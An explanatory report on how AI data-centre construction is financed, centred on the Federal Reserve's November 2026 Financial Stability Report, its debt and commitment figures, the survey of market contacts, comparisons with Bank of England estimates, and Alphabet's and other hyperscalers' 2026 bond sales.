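# Borrowing to build AI data centres and the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability warning

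## What the Federal Reserve reported in November 2026

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of the specialised chips that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of electricity costs about $41 billion, with about two-thirds going to computing equipment and the rest to property and power supply. The largest US builders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Those five invested a total of about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and they are projected to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. That would be the first year their investment exceeds the cash their businesses generate, so they have turned to lenders and outside investors for more of the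 money.

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined for the first time how companies finance the construction of AI data centres. The analysis appeared in its Financial Stability Report, a twice-yearly assessment of weaknesses in the US financial system. The report also included a survey of 23 people who work in finance, 20 of whom named AI as a risk. Many of the headlines came from this survey.

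### How companies borrow

A company can borrow from a bank or a small group of lenders by taking out a loan, or from many investors at once by selling bonds. The buyer of a $1,000 bond typically pays about $1,000, collects interest every year and gets $1,000 back on a fixed date, the bond's maturity. Investors trade bonds in the meantime, so the price shows from day to day how safe they think the borrower is.

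Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. The upper grades are called investment grade. The lower grades are called high yield, because lenders want more interest from borrowers who are more likely to default. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much high-yield debt they hold, so a company downgraded to high yield can lose many lenders at once.

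The credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with the government on a bond of the same maturity. If the US government pays 4.5% on a ten-year bond and a company pays 5.5%, the company's spread is one percentage point. Spreads widen when investors grow nervous about default. A narrow spread can mean either that the borrower is safe or that lenders are being careless.

Most large companies repay a bond by refinancing, which means they sell a new bond and use the money to pay off the old one. This works as long as lenders are willing and interest rates are manageable when the old debt falls due. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, a chapter of the May 2026 report, lists higher interest rates as a danger because they could hurt businesses that have high leverage and debts to refinance soon.

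Leverage means using borrowed money to buy more than one could with one's own money alone. Suppose a developer builds a $100 million data centre with $50 million of its own and $50 million of debt, and the building then loses a fifth of its value. The developer's stake falls from $50 million to $30 million, a loss of 40%, and the lenders are still covered. With $90 million of debt, the same fall would wipe out the developer's $10 million and leave the lenders $10 million short.

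Data-centre financing also uses private credit and special-purpose vehicles. Private credit means loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to borrowers, outside banks and public bond markets. These loans seldom trade, so outsiders cannot follow a daily price. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. If the project fails, its lenders can usually claim the project's assets but cannot pursue the larger company behind it, unless that company has given them a guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that data-centre financing is shifting towards both, along with leases and joint ventures. In his account, these structures raise more money than the hyperscalers could supply alone, but they also put more debt on individual projects and make it harder to see who has promised to pay what.

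### What kind of document the report is

The Federal Reserve Board, the central bank's governing body, uses the report to explain how it judges the financial system's ability to withstand shocks and to give its current assessment, according to Newsroom America's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Board separates weaknesses from the events that might expose them. The overview of the May edition of the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists four categories of weakness: asset valuations, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding risks. It describes near-term risks separately, as events that "if realized, could interact with these vulnerabilities".

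The report therefore describes risks that depend on what else happens. Heavy borrowing by a hedge fund may harm nobody while prices rise, but it starts to matter when prices fall and the fund has to sell. The Fed treated AI in the same way in November. AI investment had been an important source of US growth during the year, and an unexpected fall in company earnings could push down share prices, tighten credit and cut investment, according to *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* in 信報, a Hong Kong business newspaper. High leverage in parts of the financial sector could then make the downturn worse. The Fed was describing how trouble could spread and did not forecast a fall in earnings. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said on 16 November that Board staff had started to model scenarios ranging from an AI growth boom to an AI disappointment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed’s first close look at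 AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*.

### The assessment, category by category

The asset valuations category covers prices that are high compared with what the assets earn, and so have further to fall. In November the Fed judged prices in most markets to be near the top of their historical range. Enthusiasm for AI helped keep share prices high, while worry about companies' spending and borrowing plans held them back somewhat, according to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, an account of the report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (樊, 2026). The ratio of share prices to expected earnings had fallen over the previous year because analysts expected companies to earn more, but it was still high.

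Corporate bond spreads, which come under the same heading, were below their long-run median in November. They had changed little since May for investment-grade borrowers and widened slightly for high-yield ones. Lenders as a whole were therefore charging less than usual for the risk of default while AI borrowing was growing fast. This is weak reassurance, since narrow spreads would also be expected if lenders had underestimated the risk.

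The Fed rated overall borrowing by businesses and households as "moderate". Business debt was still falling slowly relative to the size of the economy, although it remained in the top quarter of its historical range. Household debt was below its historical median on the same measure, and most homeowners had a good deal of equity in their homes. Late payments on car loans, however, were well above their usual level. The "moderate" rating covers total debt across the economy, so it is consistent with the warning about borrowing for data centres, which is one part of that total and is growing very quickly in forms that are hard to follow.

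The Fed was more worried about leverage in the financial sector, though not at banks. It described the banking system as sound and resilient, with capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk) close to record levels. Banks still had large paper losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions, had more leverage than at any time since the data begin in 2013, and a small number of large funds accounted for most of it. Leverage at life insurers was also high by historical standards.

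Funding risk is the danger that a bank or fund's lenders or investors all ask for their money back at once. The Fed rated it moderate. Pressure on bank deposits was well below its 2022 peak. The weak spot was business development companies, which are US investment funds that lend to mid-sized companies and are often sold to individuals. 樊 reports that their prices had dropped, investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and some funds were still capping withdrawals.

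### The section on data centres

The new material appeared in a section on business borrowing titled "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg found nothing like it in the five previous editions; the nearest was a discussion of AI and algorithmic trading in November 2025. Using data up to 28 October 2026, the Fed found that new "advanced-computing debt", its term for borrowing that pays for AI data centres and their equipment, had risen sharply to more than $680 billion by October. It also counted over $3 trillion of promises that do not appear as debt in the accounts of seven large technology companies. These are leases on buildings not yet handed over, take-or-pay contracts (under which a buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it) and residual value guarantees, which oblige the guarantor to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than a set amount on a future date.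 Such promises let a company with strong credit support a weaker borrower's project without any immediate effect on its own balance sheet. Chip designers and hyperscalers also often buy shares in those same borrowers, so money circulates between supplier and customer, which is known as circular financing. 信報 reports that the Fed saw two possible consequences in a downturn. The large companies might absorb the losses and shield everyone else, or they might turn out to be far more exposed than their stated debts suggest. The Fed concluded that the links between builders, bond markets, private lenders and special-purpose vehicles are a weakness that needs close monitoring, and it put the largest US banks' exposure at close to $1 trillion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) notes that this figure includes utilities as well as technology firms.

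The market changed between the report's cut-off date and its publication on 13 November. On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips and one of the seven companies in the Fed's count. The report does not take his resignation into account.

### The survey

Before each report, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask market contacts what they see as the main risks to US financial stability. For the November edition, they spoke in September and October to 23 people at banks, broker-dealers, advisory firms and investment funds. The Fed published the results as percentages, and 4Nieuws' *AI en financiële stabiliteit* (2026), an article from a Belgian news site, converted them back into numbers of people.

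| Risk | Autumn 2026, 23 contacts | Spring 2026, 20 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87% (20) | 50% (10) |
| Broad fall in risky assets | 52% (12) | 35% (7) |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 48% (11) | 20% (4) |
| Cyberattacks | 43% (10) | 20% (4) |
| Sustainability of US government debt | 43% (10) | 30% (6) |

Contacts could name several risks, so the percentages in the autumn column add up to far more than 100%. Each percentage is the share of contacts who mentioned a risk. The figures don't measure how many contacts thought AI was the most dangerous risk, or how likely they thought a crisis was. However, according to 樊, the contacts thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the gravest consequences.

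The "AI" category also covered several different risks. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), the contacts who named it were concerned about cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing, and the chance that slower growth in AI earnings would drag down the whole stock market. Only the financing directly concerns debt. A contact who fears that criminals will use AI to break into a bank counts towards the 87% just as much as one who fears a default by a data-centre developer, so the figure does not measure worry about borrowing.

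The autumn survey had only 23 contacts, so one person more or less moves a result by 4.3 percentage points, as 4Nieuws points out. The New York Fed's staff seek these views as part of their market intelligence and do not draw a random sample, so the comparison with spring depends on how similar the two groups were. All five risks in the table rose, partly because the table shows the five that ranked highest in autumn. Even so, the number of people citing AI rose from 10 out of 20 to 20 out of 23, which is too large a change to be explained by one or two people changing their minds. This is decent evidence that concern about AI spread among people who deal in these markets, but a poor guide to how much money anyone stands to lose.

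The survey contacts, rather than the Fed, named AI the top risk. The Fed wrote in the report that the survey summarises the contacts' views and does not represent those of the Board or the New York Fed. Summaries usually attributed the ranking to the Fed, as *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* (Whitehead, 2026) did, which is understandable as shorthand but inaccurate. The Fed's own comments on AI borrowing are in the section on data centres, where it called for monitoring and gave no ranking.

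The top risk also changes from year to year. US government debt ranked first in the survey published in November 2024, according to investingLive's *Fed* (2024). The New York Fed spoke to 24 contacts for that survey between August and October. A year later, policy uncertainty ranked first, including uncertainty about trade policy and the central bank's independence, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025).

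### How the concern grew

AI first stood out as a concern in that November 2025 survey, where 30% of the contacts named it as a possible shock over the following 12 to 18 months. They worried mainly about share prices. WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025) summarised their concern that enthusiasm for AI had driven much of the recent rise in the stock market and that a change of mood could bring large losses. In the overview to its November *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Fed itself judged asset valuations to be elevated, based on data up to 23 October.

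Philip Jefferson, then the Fed's vice chair, raised the issue of debt two weeks later in *AI, the economy, and financial stability*, a speech he gave in Cleveland on 21 November 2025. He began with the survey's findings and then discussed how AI companies pay for their investment. Market reports suggested that they might be borrowing more, from both public and private lenders, and some analysts expected future AI infrastructure to need a lot more debt. If they were right, he said, leverage in the sector could rise, and "so could the losses if sentiment toward AI shifts". Treasury Today quoted the passage alongside the views of Governor Lisa Cook, who chairs the Board's committee on financial stability and spoke about private credit that same month. Jefferson promised to watch the trend but offered no estimate of his own.

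By the spring of 2026 half the contacts were naming AI, but the May report had no separate section on data-centre debt. The November report included one, with figures for what Jefferson had described a year earlier only as a possibility. As the borrowing grew, the Fed shifted its attention from AI companies' share prices to the debts of those companies and their partners. Governor Michael Barr returned to the subject in a speech three days after the report came out.

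In minutes published in November 2026, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, also expressed concern about the risks AI poses to financial stability. The European Central Bank raised the same concern, and Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported both on 19 November. According to the minutes, some committee members also raised the possibility of increasing interest rates by half a percentage point in December. Much private credit carries a floating rate that moves with the central bank's rate, so such an increase would soon raise what those borrowers pay on existing debt.

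## How much has been borrowed, and why the counts differ

Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 range from $228 billion to more than $800 billion, and figures that include leases and guarantees reach $4 trillion. Few of them contradict each other, since they cover different groups of companies, and some measure new debt while others measure everything a company owes or might have to pay.

### The Federal Reserve's count of new debt

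The Fed's figure of more than $680 billion for advanced-computing debt covers issuance in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Lichtenberg. Issuance is the new debt sold during a period, without subtracting the old debt repaid in that period. A developer might take out a $2 billion bank loan to build a data centre and then sell $2 billion of bonds to repay the bank. The bonds would count as new issuance, although the developer would owe no more than before.

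Lichtenberg describes the 2026 figure as about five times the 2023 one, but that compares ten months of 2026 with all twelve of 2023. The monthly average rose slightly more than sixfold, from about $11 billion to about $68 billion. The comparison also leaves out 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show growth in the past year. The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, has a narrower forecast that is more useful for judging recent growth. It expects AI-related bond sales by hyperscalers to more than double in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

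The Fed also measured AI borrowing as a share of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issue. Advanced computing accounted for less than 6% of that debt in 2023 and about 31% in 2026. These figures leave out banks, insurers and other financial firms, which sell many bonds themselves. They also count only new debt, so a pension fund that has bought corporate bonds steadily for twenty years probably has a much smaller share of its holdings tied to AI than a fund that invested all its money in 2026.

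The Fed estimated outstanding debt, whenever it was sold, at more than $1.1 trillion in October 2026. The Fed calls this "public debt", meaning debt sold in public markets, not government borrowing. If the estimate covers the same kinds of debt as the issuance figure, and most of the 2026 debt is still outstanding, about three-fifths of the total is less than a year old. Few of these borrowers would have had to refinance yet, so a clean repayment record so far is weak evidence that they will be able to refinance later.

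All these figures depend on a judgement about which debt is tied to AI. That judgement is easy for debt issued by a data centre's special-purpose vehicle. It is harder for Amazon's bonds, because the company can spend the proceeds on warehouses as well as chips, and money it raises for one purpose frees its own cash for another.

### What the count leaves out

The $680 billion omits some AI borrowing. The Fed counted public deals and Rule 144A securities but excluded Section 4(a)(2) private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Rule 144A and Section 4(a)(2) are parts of US securities law that let companies raise money without registration. A company that sells bonds to the public generally has to register them with the regulator and publish detailed information about itself.

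In a typical Rule 144A deal, a company sells its bonds to an investment bank, which resells them to large institutions, generally those with at least $100 million invested in securities. The rule exempts only the resale from registration, according to the California State Treasurer, and is based on the assumption that such institutions are sophisticated enough to understand the risks. The buyers can then trade the bonds among themselves, so the bonds have market prices and outsiders can count them. Campbell's *AI Borrowers Tap a $3.5 Trillion Market Hiding in Plain Sight* describes the market's growing use in AI finance.

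In a Section 4(a)(2) placement, a company negotiates directly with a small number of investors, often life insurers, who tend to keep the debt until it matures. It seldom trades, and the terms may never become public. (The first step of a Rule 144A deal, the sale to the bank, usually relies on Section 4(a)(2) too. The Fed's exclusion presumably applies to debt that stays with its first buyers.)

Both categories consist of securities. EconoTimes' description of the coverage does not mention loans, so the count probably also misses most lending by banks and private credit funds. 樊 reports large private credit deals, and the Fed acknowledges that such deals make total outstanding debt harder to measure.

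The $680 billion therefore probably understates total AI borrowing. The shortfall is likely to be greatest among project companies and smaller developers, because they depend most on private lenders. It may also be growing. Long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements are paying for a rising share of AI investment, according to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

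Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave a broader figure on 10 November. She said AI-related borrowing was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, including corporate bonds, private credit and project finance (lending that a single project repays from its own income), according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). Her figure covers the whole year and the Fed's $680 billion covers only part of it, so the difference between them doesn't measure private credit. If companies kept issuing $68 billion a month, the Fed's narrower count would reach about $816 billion by the end of December. Bowman gave $800 billion as a minimum, and the total with private loans could be well above it.

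### Debt and promises at seven companies

The Fed made a separate count for Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It found about $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets, more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments.

The $800 billion is all the companies' debt, whatever it was for. Broadcom, for example, borrowed heavily in 2023 to buy the software company VMware. The figure leaves out borrowing by developers, cloud start-ups and special-purpose vehicles, which the Fed includes in its advanced-computing total. The $800 billion and the $1.1 trillion overlap, so adding them would count many bonds twice.

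Accounts differ on when the seven companies' debt passed $800 billion. EconoTimes reported that it had done so by the second quarter of 2026. Governor Michael Barr, citing the Fed's report in a speech in Milan on 16 November, said that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end", as quoted by Lichtenberg. Barr's version is more likely to be right, because he would have had little reason to forecast something that had already happened. The Fed's chart of these obligations ends in the second quarter, and EconoTimes may have attached that date to an amount the Fed expected later. The debt was probably heading for $800 billion by the end of 2026, but its mid-year level is uncertain.

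Bowman's $800 billion is one year's new borrowing across the industry, while Barr's $800 billion is the unpaid debt of seven companies, some of it borrowed years ago. The five largest hyperscalers' projected investment for 2026 is also more than $800 billion, but that figure measures spending rather than borrowing.

### Why the promises cannot be added to the debt

Barr described the $3 trillion of promises as a "potential maximum nominal value". EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that they include energy contracts as well as the leases and guarantees. The Fed says these amounts are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt.

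"Undiscounted" means that a dollar due in 15 years counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. Suppose a company signs a lease with rent of $100 million a year for 15 years. Undiscounted, that is a commitment of $1.5 billion. Now suppose that the company instead borrows money at 6% interest and repays it in 15 yearly instalments of $100 million. The amount it could borrow on those terms is

$100 million × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $971 million.

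The company's accounts would show a debt of $971 million at the start, because debt figures leave out future interest. The yearly payments are identical, but the lease looks more than 50% larger than the loan. The gap widens with longer contracts and higher interest rates.

The word "maximum" matters most for guarantees. If a company guarantees that a data centre will be worth at least $1 billion in 2031 and it then sells for $800 million, the company owes $200 million. If it sells for $1 billion or more, the company owes nothing. The company would owe the maximum, the full $1 billion, only if the building were worthless. A total of such maximums is therefore the amount companies would owe if every guaranteed asset lost all its value.

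Companies are much more likely to pay the full amount on leases and take-or-pay contracts, but they receive something in return, such as electricity. If demand for AI is strong, a company would have needed to buy that electricity anyway. In a downturn, it would lose the difference between the agreed price and what the electricity was then worth to it, for its own use or for resale. The total may also include promises the seven companies have made to each other. If one has agreed to buy computing capacity from another, the payment is a cost to the first and income to the second, so the group as a whole is no poorer.

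Barr said that these promises had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt. Under US accounting rules, a lease becomes a liability on the balance sheet once the company gains use of the building. Much of the $1 trillion will therefore appear there over the next few years, even if nobody signs another lease. The guarantees could also fall due together, because a slump in demand for AI would lower the value of many data centres and chips at once. The $3 trillion is best understood as the most the companies might pay over many years, before subtracting the value of anything they receive in exchange.

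The $3.8 trillion in the headline of Mark (2026), *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads*, is the sum of two amounts that Barr gave separately. Mark acknowledges in the article that $3 trillion of it is a potential maximum and not conventional debt.

### The Bank of England's total

The Bank of England's own *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That total combines debt already issued with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (promises to supply money if another source fails), according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

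The Bank therefore added debt and promises together to reach $4 trillion. This is reasonable for a figure labelled "potential exposure", which is meant to show the most that could be at stake, but it would be wrong to report it as debt or expected losses.

The Bank's total is close to the sum of the Fed's figures, but the two cover different groups of companies. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, lists the Bank's hyperscalers as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, the rocket company that also runs AI data centres. The Fed's group has Broadcom and Nvidia instead of SpaceX. The totals are therefore close partly by chance. They also only weakly confirm each other, because five companies are in both groups and both central banks presumably took much of their data from those companies' published accounts.

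### How 8% and 31% can both be right

The Bank expects the hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, equal to about 8% of investment-grade corporate issuance. The Fed's share for advanced computing is about 31%. The percentages differ because the two central banks divide different amounts of borrowing by the size of different markets.

The Bank's 8% includes only the hyperscalers' bonds, while the Fed's 31% also includes bonds from other investment-grade borrowers, such as chip designers. The markets used to calculate these shares differ even more. The Bank's market is worldwide, according to EconoTimes, and apparently includes bonds sold by banks and insurers. The Fed's market excludes financial companies and is presumably the US market, since its report is about the US financial system.

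The percentages roughly indicate the size of each market. If $305 billion is 8% of the Bank's market, that market is about $3.8 trillion a year. The size of the Fed's market depends on how much of the $680 billion is investment grade. If all of it were, a 31% share would imply a market of about $2.2 trillion, which is the upper limit. EconoTimes quotes an estimate of about $368 billion for investment-grade AI bonds, which would make the Fed's market about $1.2 trillion.

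The gap between 8% and 31% comes mostly from the size of the market used. The same $368 billion is just under 10% of the Bank's $3.8 trillion market, so including more borrowers raises the share only from 8% to about 10%. Using the Fed's smaller market raises it the rest of the way to 31%. If the whole $680 billion were investment grade, including more borrowers would raise the share to about 18%, but the smaller market would still account for over half the gap. These figures are approximate, partly because the Bank's figure is a forecast for the full year and the Fed's data stop in October.

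Which percentage is more useful depends on the investor. For a global fund that buys every kind of investment-grade corporate bond, hyperscalers account for about one dollar in twelve of the year's new supply. For an investor limited to US industrial and technology companies, AI accounts for nearly a third of the new supply, which leaves much less room to diversify.

### Other estimates of borrowing in 2026

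EconoTimes reports several more totals for the year. The table sets them beside the official figures, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Source | Amount | Borrowers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate quoted by EconoTimes | $228–296 billion | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Bonds |
| Bank of England | More than $305 billion | Six hyperscalers | AI-related bonds, full-year forecast |
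| Estimate quoted by EconoTimes | About $368 billion | Investment-grade AI borrowers | Bonds |
| "Market estimate" quoted by EconoTimes | $599 billion | Not stated | AI-related debt |
| Estimates quoted by EconoTimes | $570–680 billion | Investment-grade and high-yield AI borrowers | Broader debt measures |
| Federal Reserve | More than $680 billion | Advanced-computing borrowers | Public and Rule 144A debt, to October |
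| Bowman | More than $800 billion | AI-related borrowers | Bonds, private credit and project finance, full-year forecast |

EconoTimes calls the $599 billion figure a "market estimate" without naming the institution that produced it or explaining what it covers. The figure probably includes high-yield debt, because it falls within the range of measures that do. The Fed's total is better to use because its source and coverage are known. EconoTimes also warns against treating the $599 billion as part of the $680 billion, so the difference of about $81 billion does not represent a particular type of debt.

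The International Monetary Fund instead added up individual deals. According to Mark, it found 14 publicly disclosed AI financing deals with $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt. In return, the companies that received the money promised $1.4 trillion of future payments, mostly for cloud services and chips. The $650 billion is close to the Fed's $680 billion, but it covers only the debt in those 14 deals, not a year's borrowing by the whole industry. The Fed's $3 trillion covers only seven companies, so it excludes any commitments made by AI start-ups in these deals.

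These numbers date quickly. Faisal reports that SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt to pay for chips in the second half of November, after the Fed's cut-off date. That deal equals almost 5% of the total the Fed counted in the year to October. Faisal also cites Bloomberg data showing that the hyperscalers had already raised more than $300 billion of bonds in nine currencies by late November. With a month left, the Bank's forecast of just over $305 billion for the full year looked likely to be too low.

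The hyperscalers' bonds nonetheless come to less than half of the Fed's total. 樊 reports that investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion, which is consistent with the $368 billion estimate for investment-grade bonds, about 54% of the total. If both figures are roughly right, others borrowed the remaining $300 billion or so, mainly lower-rated companies and projects set up to borrow in their own name. Those borrowers have much less income to fall back on, and many need a hyperscaler's lease or guarantee to borrow at all.

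## Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft: bonds sold by the strongest borrowers

The hyperscalers have some of the largest incomes in business, and for years they paid for their data centres from them. In 2026 several of them began to spend more than they took in, so their free cash flow turned negative. Free cash flow is operating cash flow (the cash that comes in from customers, less running costs, interest and tax) minus capital expenditure (the money spent on buildings and equipment). A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

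### From profits to bonds

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $42.3 billion of operating cash in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Its free cash flow was therefore minus $9.1 billion, compared with minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter. Rijo's quarterly growth rates imply capital expenditure of about $91 billion in 2025. Alphabet forecasts $195–205 billion for 2026, a range it raised in July from $180–190 billion, according to *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (EconoTimes, 2026).

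Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the same quarter. Profit and cash flow can diverge like this because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is used. Alphabet paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit. The rest will reduce profits in later years.

Some of the third-quarter shortfall may be temporary, because about $17.4 billion of cash went into working capital, which includes unpaid customer bills and unsold stock. Without that, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. But Alphabet has to spend at least $63 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its spending forecast, which is more than the cash it would have taken in during the third quarter even without the increase in working capital.

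Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, even though its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Alphabet's free cash flow was still positive over the same period, at $19.7 billion. Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, though D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that this includes robots and satellites. Fortune reported in October that Microsoft plans to spend about $170 billion in 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion. Meta's free cash flow has also turned negative.

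### How an investment-grade bond sale works

A company that wants to sell bonds hires investment banks. The banks announce how much the company hopes to raise, the maturities on offer and a suggested spread for each, and fund managers place orders. If the orders far exceed the bonds available, the banks lower the spread and some investors drop out. The company then sets the price and the banks divide the bonds among the investors. The whole process often takes place within a day.

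On 9 February 2026 Alphabet set out to borrow $15 billion by selling bonds and borrowed $20 billion, its largest dollar bond sale until then, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). Investors had expected the 40-year bonds to pay 1.2 percentage points more than US government bonds. After investors placed more than $100 billion of orders, Alphabet paid only 0.95 points more, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet Raises $20 Bn to Supercharge AI, Data Centre Expansion* (2026). The difference saves Alphabet $2.5 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed, or $100 million over the life of the bonds.

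Order totals exaggerate demand because investors tend to ask for more bonds than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction of their order. The totals are also a poor guide to a borrower's safety, because a riskier company can usually find buyers by paying a higher spread. Oracle's credit is much weaker than Alphabet's, yet its $25 billion sale a few days earlier attracted a record $129 billion of orders (navnoorbawa, 2026, *Alphabet's $20 Billion Bond Offering*).

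These bonds are a claim on the whole company. Alphabet said in its filing for a later sale, in May, that it would use the proceeds for general corporate purposes, so repayment does not depend on any particular data centre. If a campus in Texas stood empty, Alphabet would still owe the interest and could pay it from search advertising revenue.

### Alphabet's year of borrowing

The day after the dollar sale, Alphabet sold bonds in sterling and Swiss francs, which took its borrowing to almost $32 billion in under 24 hours. Both were the largest corporate bond sales ever in their markets, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026), and the sterling sale included a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company since the dot-com era. AI chips become obsolete within a few years, so buyers of the 100-year bond are relying on Alphabet to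 find new sources of profit many times over.

Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026) describes how Alphabet borrowed in euros and Canadian dollars in May, then began to market bonds in yen almost immediately afterwards. Invezz's *Alphabet's euro bond offering sees strong demand despite AI debt concerns* (2026) called the May sale the company's largest in euros. Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026) found that Alphabet had to pay wider spreads than in November 2025 at the same maturities. The new-issue concession, the extra yield a company offers over its existing bonds to attract buyers, rose from 7.8 to 8.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On €9 billion, the increase cost Alphabet about €900,000 a year.

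In July, Alphabet's higher spending forecast helped set off a sell-off in technology companies' bonds. By August investors had returned, at least for the strongest companies, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs* put peak demand for Alphabet's $25 billion bond sale at about $115 billion.

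In November Alphabet sold bonds in four currencies. The euro sale, covered in Kitson's *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (2026), followed a period of instability in technology shares. Ten days later Alphabet sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) gave the early orders, which included some from the banks arranging the deals, and EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026) gave the yields. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reported the Canadian sale that followed.

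| 2026 sale | Amount | Maturities and price | Orders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | $20 billion | Seven parts; 40-year bonds at 0.95 points over US government bonds | Over $100 billion | Outlook Business |
| 10 February | Almost $12 billion, in sterling and Swiss francs | Includes a 100-year sterling bond | Not reported | Bloomberg |
| May | €9 billion | Six parts; average concession of 8.8 basis points | Over €25 billion | Treasury & Risk, Invezz |
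| August | $25 billion | Not reported | About $115 billion at the peak | Channel Insider |
| 2 November | €6 billion | Seven parts | Over €17 billion | Kitson |
| 12 November | Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, total not reported | 2 to 30 years; yields of 2.5% to 5.2% | About $5 billion early in the sale | AsiaOne, EconoTimes |
| 20 November | C$6 billion (US$4.19 billion) | Four parts | Not reported | BNN Bloomberg |

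In the first nine months of the year, Alphabet issued $45 billion of dollar bonds and the equivalent of $35.8 billion in other currencies, according to EconoTimes. The November sales took the total past $90 billion. Orders for its euro bonds were about 2.8 times the amount on offer in both May and November, so demand in that market had not obviously weakened between the two sales.

Alphabet also sold shares. In June it expanded a package of share sales to $84.75 billion, Channel Insider reports, and it raised about $50 billion of that before the end of the month. It sold another $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter and bought none back. New shares dilute existing owners, but the company never has to repay the money.

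### The other three companies

Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, the largest investment-grade sale ever that did not pay for a takeover, according to The Standard's *Alphabet's debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* (2026). When it sold bonds again in the spring of 2026, it paid wider spreads on nearly all six parts of the deal, and peak orders were lower. In addition to its own bonds, Meta raises debt through a separate company that owns its Hyperion data centre.

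Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025 and $25 billion in a single sale in 2026. It also set the record for the largest corporate bond sale in euros.

Microsoft seems to have borrowed least. The Standard lists large bond sales by Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon between September and November 2025 but none by Microsoft, which also had no part in the record-breaking deals of 2026. It started with more cash to spare. In its financial year to June 2025, its operations brought in about $136 billion, and it spent about $65 billion on property and equipment. It also rents computing capacity from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which do the borrowing themselves. Microsoft now plans to spend about $170 billion, so it must have much less to spare.

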